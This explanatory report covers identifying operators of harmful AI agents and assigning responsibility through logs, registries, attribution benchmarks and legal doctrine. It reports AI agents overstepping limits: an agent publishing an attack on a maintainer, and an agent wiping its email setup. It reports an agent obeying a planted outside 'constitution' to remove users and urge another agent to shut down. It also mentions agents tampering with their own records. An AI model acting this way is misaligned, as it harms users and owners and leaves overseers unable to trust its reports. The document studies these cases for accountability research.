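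0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 20) ≈ 3.8%.

A second round with newly chosen properties would improve this greatly. If the two rounds were independent and the same conversations were active in both, the right conversation would match twice with probability 0.79², or about 62%. An expected 10,000 × 0.002², or 0.04, other conversations would also match twice. A conversation that matched twice would therefore have about a 94% chance of being the right one. In practice the rounds would not be fully independent, because somebody whose conversations naturally contain many of the listed properties is more likely to match both times.

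Chocron and colleagues therefore treat a match as a lead. The host returns a ranked list for people to review, and should set its threshold based on what will happen to anyone it wrongly identifies.

A random code almost never matches by chance, but it can still point to bystanders. Many people were following the matplotlib dispute, and Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research it. Any chatbot that opened a page containing the code would have put it in the log of an innocent user's session. Text aimed at the agent may have interrupted other people's sessions in a similar way. Shambaugh's chatbots often broke off, and readers suggested that people had covered the agent's pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to continue. A host could rule out most bystanders by checking whether the same session had produced the agent's public comments.

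### Which operators it would miss

The method cannot find an operator who runs the model on their own computer, because no outside company has a log. This gap is serious because anybody can download a capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model. If a company hosts the open-weight model for its customers, the operator can still be traced. Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals often prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. However, a less capable model is enough for an agent to write an insulting blog post.

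The account may also belong to someone other than the operator. If a system provider pays for the model and sells the finished agent to thousands of customers, the search leads to the provider, which must then search its own records for the operator. The search will fail if the host keeps no text for the customer involved or ignores requests from abroad.

For everyone else, the main concern is privacy. The search takes place inside the host, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations, and ordinary users don't have to register. But the same technique could find a journalist who pasted a marked government document into a chatbot. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties, keep records for audit and require the host to review each match before acting, but these safeguards depend heavily on who counts as authorised.

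If MJ Rathbun was using a hosted model when it read the code, the search would have found an account. The host's older logs for that account might also have shown who ordered the attack, since they could include the soul document and any message telling the agent to retaliate. But the operator switched providers, so the company that received the code might not have been the one whose model wrote the attack.

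### Giving agents identifiers in advance

Agents could carry identification from the beginning, whereas a marker search starts only after something has gone wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discussed agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that each running copy of a system could have its own identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argued that linking an agent's actions to a person or legal entity would help others trust the agent and discourage misuse.

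Engineers have since worked on several technical versions. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, began work on Web Bot Auth, which lets an automated program sign its requests to websites. A website can then check which service sent a request, but not which of that service's customers was behind it. *Registering the Machine* describes ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The standard gives each agent a permanent identifier and a place to record other people's feedback. However, the owner is registered as a blockchain address, which may not reveal a name.

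The proposal that best fits Shambaugh's problem came out of a workshop in August (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). An operator would register an agent with an independent registry, which would issue it an identifier like a car's number plate. Strangers could see that the agent was registered but not who was responsible for it. If it caused harm, they could ask the registry to trace the person or company responsible, and a neutral third party could hold sensitive details until legal process required their release. The registry could also record which models the agent uses and what its operator has authorised it to do.

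One difficulty is that agents are easy to copy. A single agent may start a thousand others that each run for less than a second, so Hadfield and colleagues want the system to record which agent each one came from. Another difficulty is that checks would be optional. A website could require identification for a bank transfer but not for a comment. That avoids many unnecessary checks, but MJ Rathbun did its damage with a blog post and a comment, and few sites would require identification for either.

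Requiring identification for agents would not be enough either, because an unregistered agent could pretend to be human. GitHub would have to make people prove they were not agents, a burden Hadfield and colleagues want to keep small. Registration would work best for operators like Andrew Bird, who had nothing to hide when he set up his gym assistant. MJ Rathbun's operator had taken care to keep their identity separate from the agent's, and would probably not have registered unless GitHub had required it.

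| Method | What it requires | Who ran MJ Rathbun? | Did somebody order the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker search | A hosted model, and a host that keeps logs and co-operates | An account, possibly in another company's name | Perhaps, from the operator's messages in the logs |
| Signed web requests | Software that signs, and a GitHub check | At most the service that sent the requests | No answer |
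| Blockchain registration | An operator who registers | A blockchain address | No answer |
| Traceable pseudonym | A GitHub requirement, and an operator who registers truthfully | A person or company, through the registry | No direct answer, though the agent's recorded authority might help |

An identifier can't show what passed between an operator and an agent. That takes a provenance record, and somebody has to have kept one.

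### How often anybody is named

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, from driver assistance to deepfakes, so they can't show how often the operators of agents go unnamed. A language model read the reports and classified the deployer, the provider and the "upstream provider" (the supplier of the component that failed) as named, described or unknown. For example, "a US regional bank" counts as described and "scammers" as unknown.

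Of the 3,828 incidents in the study's full collection that involved malicious actors or misuse, 1,706 (about 45%) had no named provider or deployer. Those cases alone make up 19% of all 9,001 incidents, so the overall share with no named provider or deployer is at least 19%. The study's main results, on whether companies had warned investors about such risks, can't be used to estimate that share because they cover only 1,901 incidents, each with a known provider or deployer that files reports with the US securities regulator.

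Misuse accounts for 43% of the full collection but 8% of the 1,901. Research that starts from a list of companies therefore leaves out many of the cases where nobody knows which company, if any, was involved.

Deployers also seem harder to identify than providers. When a second language model repeated part of the work, it agreed with the first less about deployers (0.66 to 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about providers (0.86 to 0.92). Part of the difficulty is that Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, which does not count a person using AI privately as a deployer. Bird would therefore probably not count as one, even though his name is public.

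The databases rely mainly on news reports, and a harm is much less likely to become news if the victim never learns that an agent was involved. Shambaugh, unlike the gym member in Melbourne, knew that an agent had attacked him and wrote about it the same day.

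## Finding the cause when several agents and people contribute

Identifying everyone involved in a harm does not establish what caused it. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the researchers knew every participant and kept the messages, but still could not say who was responsible for the damage.

### Six agents in a laboratory

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, like those in the gym and matplotlib cases. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands, install software and rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an "owner", the study's word for its operator. Shapira and colleagues report eleven cases, which show that certain failures can happen but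 not how often they do.

In the first case, a researcher called Natalie gave an agent, Ash, a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash let slip that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, because its setup was incomplete. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine, and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. (The study's discussion says Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage.)

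Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be to blame: Natalie, who asked for the deletion; Ash, which carried out the reset; Chris, who had not restricted who could give Ash orders; the developers of the agent software, which let Ash run any command; and the model developer, whose training produced a model that gave way under pressure. They don't settle who is responsible. A different choice by almost any of the five would have saved the email setup, so asking who could have prevented the harm rules out few of them.

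In another case, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside website, and the researcher later edited it to add rules against the interests of Ash's owner. Ash followed them. It removed people from the server and wrote to another agent, Flux, to try to make Flux shut down. It also passed the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being told to.

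If Jarvis had also obeyed the constitution, its log would have pointed to Ash, and Ash's log would have pointed to a web page whose author had no authority over either agent. An investigator who opened the link later might find different text from what Ash had read. OpenAI's test agents also took goals from one another in July.

A third case did little damage but is even harder to attribute to one act. A researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They also designed a system for co-ordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. The owners paid for this, but no single message was wasteful enough to call the cause.

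The idea for that test came from a mistake. A person had been prompting some agents every few messages, but their owner thought they were stuck in an endless conversation, panicked and shut Flux down. The owner misjudged the cause even though the conversation took place in the laboratory's own chat.

### Can software find the decisive mistake?

Developers face a simpler version of this problem when they want to know what to fix after a team of agents fails at a task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed run and identify which agent caused the failure and at which step.

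Under one definition, a mistaken step in a failed run is a "decisive error" if the run succeeds when that step is corrected, the earlier steps are left alone and the later ones are adjusted accordingly. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the step that went wrong.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents whose task was counting the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched a ranking at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error was the oversight at step 16, three steps before the wrong answer.

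Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. The labels treated as correct are therefore expert opinions, the same kind of evidence a court would get.

The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure gave a model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the responsible step went through the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at identifying the step was close to zero. The methods were better at identifying which agent failed most often across many runs. That helps a developer who wants to improve a product, but it is less useful for a victim's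 claim, which concerns a single run.

Results improved greatly in 2026. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how an error spreads from step to step, then ask a model whether fixing each suspect step would have made the run succeed. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) first have a model turn the log into a map of which agents used which other agents' work. The table gives the accuracy of identifying the agent, then the step, that caused the failure. Who&When has 126 shorter logs and 58 mostly longer ones, and the combined figures in the first two rows are weighted averages.

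| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% | 69.0% / 44.6% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% | 68.9% / 47.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 72.3% / 52.7% |

Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, the main model in the 2025 study, so their gains come from the method, not a newer model. The table may already be out of date. In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reported in *CoLFA* better step accuracy than ten earlier methods at a much lower cost, though the ten did not include the three above.

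Even the best method in the table identifies the wrong step nearly half the time. That may be accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but it is poor evidence against a company that denies causing a loss.

How the log is presented also affects how accurately a model analyzes it. Bakish and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 46.4% of the shorter logs when it read them raw and in 55.2% when they used their full method. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved from 20.6% to 48.4% when they only grouped consecutive steps by the same agent and kept the wording the same. In a lawsuit, a company that formats its own log could therefore influence an automated analysis through the formatting alone.

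A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses failures with known causes instead of relying on expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues identified the right step 80.3% of the time, and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs they used to test that. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

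But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the benchmark's labels had learned to look for where one agent's written reasoning stopped. They beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points on that agent's runs, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after the original stopping place. The lower scores on natural failures better indicate what an investigator can expect.

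Even a method with a perfect score could only choose a cause from the steps in the log. It could not identify Chris's failure to restrict who could command Ash, or the lack of a tool for deleting emails, because neither was a step.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a broader search in which investigators, where feasible, replay a failed case and change the model, instructions and tools independently. If they can't isolate the cause, they label the failure "multi-cause or unknown", which is more useful than a confident guess. But changing one thing at a time can miss real causes.

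### When either flaw would have been enough

Suppose a manager asks an agent to email Anna her payslip. A flaw in the model makes it add the whole staff list to the recipients, and a separate flaw in the email tool copies every message to the same list. Everyone at the company learns Anna's salary.

The leak requires the request and at least one of two flaws, the model's or the tool's. In this case, the request and both flaws are present.

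Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a factor counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Only U's request passes, because without it there would have been no email to leak. The model's flaw and the tool's flaw both fail, because either flaw alone was enough to send the message to everyone. Investigators who replayed the case, repairing one component at a time, would see the leak recur each time and might clear both companies.

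The definition of a decisive error gives a different answer, which depends on its wording. Zhang and colleagues adjust later steps "to ensure correctness". If that includes correcting the tool's behaviour, fixing the model's step prevents the leak, and the model gets all the blame because its error came first. Liao and colleagues let the later steps "unfold accordingly". The tool would then leak the payslip even if the model's step were fixed, so neither flaw is decisive.

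Shapley values divide a harm among its causes instead of choosing one. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the gains from co-operation. The method adds the factors one at a time and assigns the harm to whichever factor completes it. It repeats this for every possible order, of which three factors have six, and averages the results.

| Order of adding | What completes the harm |
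|---|---|
| U, A, B | A |
| U, B, A | B |
| A, U, B | U |
| A, B, U | U |
| B, U, A | U |
| B, A, U | U |

U completes the harm in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The shares are therefore

U = 4/6 = 2/3, A = 1/6, B = 1/6.

This improves on the but-for test because both flaws now count for something. But the manager, who did nothing wrong, gets two-thirds. Shapley values measure how often a factor makes the difference, and a request necessary for the harm often does. They don't account for whether the request was reasonable, whether anyone had warned the model developer, or how much it would have cost the tool provider to fix its software.

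The user's share even grows as more companies make mistakes. With *n* flaws, each of which would have been enough, the request completes the harm in every order except those in which it comes first. Its share is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

With nine flawed components, the innocent manager would get 90% and each flaw about 1.1%.

The shares also depend on which causes somebody chooses to list. The leak also needed a working internet connection. If the list includes it, the connection and the request get 5/12 each, and each flaw's share falls to 1/12. If the list leaves out the request as a normal part of office life, each flaw gets half. That looks much fairer only because somebody had already decided that the manager was not at fault. An equal division between the companies would still be wrong if one had ignored complaints for a year and the other could not have found its flaw.

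The loss of PocketOS's database raises the opposite difficulty. All six conditions were necessary, so each passes the but-for test and gets a Shapley value of one-sixth. These equal shares would not show that Railway could have prevented the loss with very little effort.

### How courts deal with sufficient causes

Courts faced this problem long before software, often in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway engine started a fire that may have joined another fire before reaching the claimant's property. Under the but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability by showing that the other fire would have burned the property anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

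The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that when several factors were each sufficient to produce a harm, each counts as a cause. Some legal scholars use a more exact test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The request was enough to leak the payslip when combined with either the model's flaw or the tool's flaw, but none of the three was enough alone. All three are therefore causes under this test.

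That answer works because a court goes on to ask who failed to take reasonable care, which rules out the manager. If both companies were careless, Anna can in many places recover her full loss from either one, and contribution proceedings between them can then take account of how badly each behaved.

Anna's case would be different if only one flaw had been active that day and nobody could tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the claimant, and one shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. This rule would help Anna if both companies had been careless, but it would not clearly help if only one had been. She would then need a record of what each component did.

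### What a provenance record would hold

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harm without such a record, and that developers must design it into the system from the start. It would contain more than an ordinary log:

- the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and messages between agents, with the state of the systems they acted on
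- a list connecting every component to whoever developed, deployed or maintained it
- evidence of how far each party's choices raised the probability of the harm
- what each party knew, or should have known, beforehand

The third item has a formula. A party's causal contribution is

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, given the same events without that party's choices).

If a payslip leaks in 30% of replays with the original model and 10% with a corrected one, the model developer's contribution is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to this contribution for every party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero for the rest. They judge foreseeability by what a well-informed party in the same role should have expected, so a company can't avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions,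 such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

The formula is a but-for test with probabilities, and it fails in Anna's case for the same reason. Either flaw alone makes the leak certain, so removing one doesn't change the probability, and each company's κ is 1 − 1 = 0. The manager's κ is 1, but she could not have foreseen the leak, so her responsibility is also zero. All responsibility would fall on institutions and none on the two companies whose products were faulty. Using Shapley values for κ, or the test of necessary parts of a sufficient set, would avoid this result.

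### Scores and weights

Hu and colleagues collect the results in a "responsibility tensor", a three-dimensional table. Each entry is a score from 0 to 1 for one party, one harm and one aspect of responsibility. They name eight aspects, including law, standards, professionalism and practice. A party's overall share of a harm is the weighted average of its scores, with a weight for each aspect.

Suppose, for Anna's leak, that only two aspects matter and that assessors have agreed on the scores below.

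| Party | Standards | Practice | Share if standards weigh 0.8 and practice 0.2 | Share if standards weigh 0.2 and practice 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Tool provider | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Institutions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model developer is the main culprit under the first set of weights and the tool provider under the second, although nobody disputes the facts. The two decimal places make the figures look as if they were measured, which they were not.

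Some entries in the table are factual. A log can show which addresses the model supplied and which ones the tool added, and company records can show who maintained each component. The causal contribution is an estimate at best, and Hu and colleagues call it "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". Deciding whether a company should have foreseen the leak means judging it against a standard, as courts already do. The weights are value judgements, so more logging can't determine them.

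Hu and colleagues accept this. To the objection that people will never agree on the weights, they reply that the table at least makes the disagreement visible, so people can challenge it. They also want the parties to record their weights before anyone uses the system, which would stop each company from choosing favourable weights after an accident. But the suppliers and the deployer would settle those weights, and Anna would have no say. A court would have little reason to hold her to their choice, just as Company Y's terms of use did not bind the cloud provider in the Singapore test case.

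Hu and colleagues trained monitors to read an unfinished run and estimate whether it was about to fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model with no special training. Such monitors could help stop an agent before it does damage, but the experiments do not test how well the paper's method divides responsibility.

A monitor can predict a failure without explaining it. In tests on web tasks, one monitor gave a risk of 0.51 to runs in which the agent had typed an unsuitable search query, and Hu and colleagues connect that warning to the developer who failed to set limits on searches. The same monitor gave a slightly higher risk, 0.55, to runs that had reached an explicit error message, which is normally a symptom of failure. Identifying who caused the failure therefore takes an argument beyond the risk score.

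### The case for compulsory records

A company can keep a provenance record of its own agents, but it has much less control when its agent hands part of a job to another company's agent. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from Company X that passes a task to one from Company Y, which calls a third from Company Z. The software chose this combination while it was running, without a person selecting it, and the deployer may not know that Y and Z took part.

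Srinivasan argues that this undermines several legal rules. Product liability rules for component makers are written for cases where somebody chose the components before selling the product. An employer's liability depends on a chain of authority, but here the chain crosses company boundaries without a human decision. A court could treat X, Y and Z as joint wrongdoers, but it would need to know what each contributed, and most such systems don't keep an adequate record of what passed between the agents.

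Srinivasan therefore proposes three legal changes. Whenever one agent hands work to another, a log should record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A common identity standard should link every agent to its developer. Legislators should say how to divide liability between companies whose agents combined without human approval. They could presume that the developer of the co-ordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise.

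That presumption could achieve much of what the other two proposals would. Anna would have someone to sue even if the logs were missing, and the co-ordinating agent's developer would have a strong reason to keep logs and to refuse work from suppliers that didn't. But it could be unfair to a small developer whose agent had called a much larger company's faulty one. The small developer would have to pay or rebut the presumption with evidence that the larger company held. Legally requiring both companies to keep records would make this less likely.

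Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility lies further along the chain, with whoever accepts an output and acts on it, because they could have refused it. In his view, an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain. This makes some sense for companies that can inspect what they receive and switch suppliers, but little for Anna's manager, who saw neither flaw and had no output to refuse.

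Much of the technology for keeping these records already exists. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, a project that has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and to protocols from Anthropic and Google that define how agents communicate with tools and with one another. Srinivasan thinks a law is still needed to require companies to use this technology.

The sender and the receiver at a handoff would each hold a copy of the same message, and after an accident they would often have opposing interests. If one copy had been altered, comparing the two would reveal the change. A single company's log doesn't allow this check, which is useful because agents have tampered with their own records, as METR found in the OpenAI case.

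But a record helps to find the cause only if it includes the right details. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher took Chris's display name and opened a new private channel with Ash, which accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files. Anyone relying on a log that stored only display names would have blamed Chris. In the constitution case, a log with only the link would not have shown that the text had changed. A useful law would have to require logs to include verified identities and a copy of whatever the agent read.

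### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The objections to a record get stronger as it has to contain more. Hu and colleagues concede that compulsory provenance would add costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. They reply that the real obstacle for agents is lack of trust, and that good records would build trust. Even if that is true of the industry as a whole, small companies would still have to pay for the records before they saw any benefit.

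They require developers to test every combination of components that might operate together before anyone uses the system. Twenty components that can all work together form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. No company could test them all. Recording what happened takes far less work than testing everything that might happen, so Srinivasan's proposal is the more realistic of the two.

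Reading the records also takes time. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' logs spent about 27 minutes on each, on average, and few of those logs were longer than 100 steps. Automated attribution would reduce that time but introduce the errors described above. A company would probably need people to read only the small number of logs connected to a complaint.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of how Anna's payslip leaked would have to contain the payslip itself. Each company in the chain might keep a copy, and her salary could leak again from any of them. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR also require companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, whereas a victim may have years to sue.

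As one compromise, most companies could store only a digital fingerprint of each message, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. A single party would keep the message itself and release it when a court required it. The fingerprints would prove that the message was genuine, but they would be of little use if that party had lost or deleted it.

Companies will also object that handoff records reveal trade secrets. An agent's instructions may be the most valuable thing its developer has written, and the next agent in the chain may belong to a competitor. This objection is weaker for the messages between agents, which the competitor has already received, than for an agent's standing instructions and written reasoning, which an investigator may need to find out why it sent a message. Courts already handle secret documents in other cases by letting only lawyers and independent experts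 see them. A victim who has to go to court for that access will still pay more and wait longer than one who can get the evidence on request.

A legislator could reduce all three problems by requiring records only for risky actions, such as payments or transfers of personal data. That would cover the payslip, but it would not have covered the start of the constitution case, when an agent and a researcher were writing rules for a chat server together and nothing looked risky.

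## How people assign blame among user, AI and developer

A good provenance record can show what an agent did and who was behind it, but it may not settle whether any of those people deserve blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody would deserve blame in a growing number of cases involving learning machines.

### The responsibility gap

Responsibility for harm involving an ordinary product depends on whether the product works as expected, because knowing what a product will do gives its user control over it. Somebody who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

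Matthias thought this arrangement would fail for a machine that changes its own behaviour. One of his examples is an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he or she misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since it went into service.

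The full argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to foresee or control what it does.
3. In those cases, neither the makers nor the users are responsible for the harm.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Nobody is responsible.

Matthias argued mainly for the claims about people, and wrote that the responsibility gap concerned the human side. The claim about the machine is easier to accept, since a machine has nothing to lose. He also thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, so it would have to find a new way to deal with the gap.

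His lift learned while it was in use. Many current agents run on a model that stays the same between releases. They are still hard to predict because their behavior depends on web pages, messages and stored notes that their makers have never seen, such as the rewritten "constitution" that Ash followed.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Matthias's argument is only about blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps that AI can create, which the table illustrates mostly with the shop's refund agent.

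| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The agent emails a stranger's address to a customer, although everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain a decision to the person it affects | The clerk cannot tell a customer why the agent refused her refund |
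| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public body's decision to citizens | A benefits office cannot explain why its agent stopped a payment, because a private contractor keeps the rules secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The agent's engineers care only about speed and regard privacy as somebody else's job |

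Closing one gap can leave the others open. A law that made the shop pay for every misdirected address would compensate the victims, but it would not give the refused customer an explanation. It also might not make the engineers more careful if the company could easily afford the damages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies had gaps like these long before AI.

### Was it wrong to use the machine at all?

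One reply to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for choosing to use something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not have foreseen those particular deaths, but knew the weapon might do something like that and had full control over whether to use it. They think the same can be true of a manager who puts an unpredictable car on the road, though they are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in that decision.

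On this reply, responsibility does not require foresight and control of the particular act. Matthias's argument is persuasive partly because "foresee and control" can refer to either the exact act or the general risk. Makers and users often can't foresee the exact act, but it is doubtful that responsibility requires this. Responsibility more plausibly requires them to foresee the general risk, which they often can. In negligence cases, courts similarly ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable.

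Matthias anticipated the reply in a footnote. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but called this a different point and added that there might have been no safer alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reasonable answer for another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, but a poor one for a gym booking, which Andrew Bird could have made on the website.

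Using an unpredictable machine can be reasonable when its benefits are large and its makers have given clear warnings and taken every sensible precaution. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody may be to blame if such a machine does harm, but deny that this is a problem, since bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI.

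### Naming the responsible person in advance

A second reply is to assign responsibility by role before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that every significant action of a system should be traceable to at least one person who knows what the system can and can't do. That person must also be able to fulfil the role and realise that others may rightly hold them responsible. This reply accepts that responsibility requires knowledge and control, but holds that someone behind a learning machine can have both. OpenAI's promised rules on who can stop a test are a step in this direction.

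A company could also, with little effort, name as responsible somebody who signs the forms but can't change or stop the agent. Holding that person responsible means denying that responsibility requires control. That is defensible when deciding who pays for the harm, because strict liability works in much the same way, but it is much harder to defend as a reason to blame the person who signed.

### The moral crumple zone

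Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

Elish's first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error". A presidential commission described wider failings but wrote that the accident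 would have been minor "except for human failures".

The operators made serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she had not designed the car, which failed to brake.

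When an agent causes harm, the person most likely to be blamed is whoever approved its actions, because the log records their approval even if the approval request left out the detail that mattered.

Elish worries that a person gets too much blame, while Matthias worries that people get too little. Both can be right about the same accident, because if nobody deserves the blame, people who want to blame somebody may choose whoever was closest.

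### Whom people blame for a bank hack

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whom people do blame. In five online studies, British and American participants read a story about Henry Brown, who uses a widely available AI system. The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, which loses millions of dollars along with its clients. The stories differ in how much of this the AI decided:

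- With low AI agency, Brown tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank.
- With medium agency, he asks it to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking by itself.
- With high agency, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank.

Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party. The table gives the average ratings for cause, blame and foreseeability, in that order. The last column gives the average difference in blame between the human and the AI, divided by a measure of how much answers varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

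| Study and story | Human | AI | Developer | Effect size for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50 people): vague request | 42 / 45 / 38 | 80 / 78 / 68 | – | 0.66 |
| 2 (159 people): Brown orders the hack | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 | – | 0.96 |
| 2: vague request | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 | – | 0.48 |
| 2: no request | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 | – | 0.44 |
| 3 (160 people): the AI orders Brown to hack | 84 / 87 / 76 | 56 / 57 / 65 | – | 0.73 |
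| 3: the AI makes a vague request and Brown hacks | 93 / 94 / 81 | 27 / 26 / 32 | – | 1.80 |
| 4 (160 people): Brown orders the hack | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 | 1.32 |
| 4: vague request | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 | 1.09 |
| 5 (160 people): Brown orders the hack | 89 / 93 / 82 | Model 52 / 48 / 50, tool 57 / 50 / 51 | – | 1.56 and 1.51 |
| 5: vague request | 25 / 28 / 18 | Model 69 / 70 / 57, tool 78 / 79 / 64 | – | 1.37 and 1.68 |

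(Studies 4 and 5 calculate the effect size differently, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. The paper also has some small reporting errors. For example, the groups in study 2 add up to 162 people.)

In study 2, participants' blame of Brown fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the method. For the vague request, the effect sizes were 0.69 for cause and 0.66 for foreseeability. Participants also rated the loss as much less likely without the AI (19) than without Brown (41), with an effect size of 0.61. These two ratings did not differ significantly when Brown had ordered the hack.

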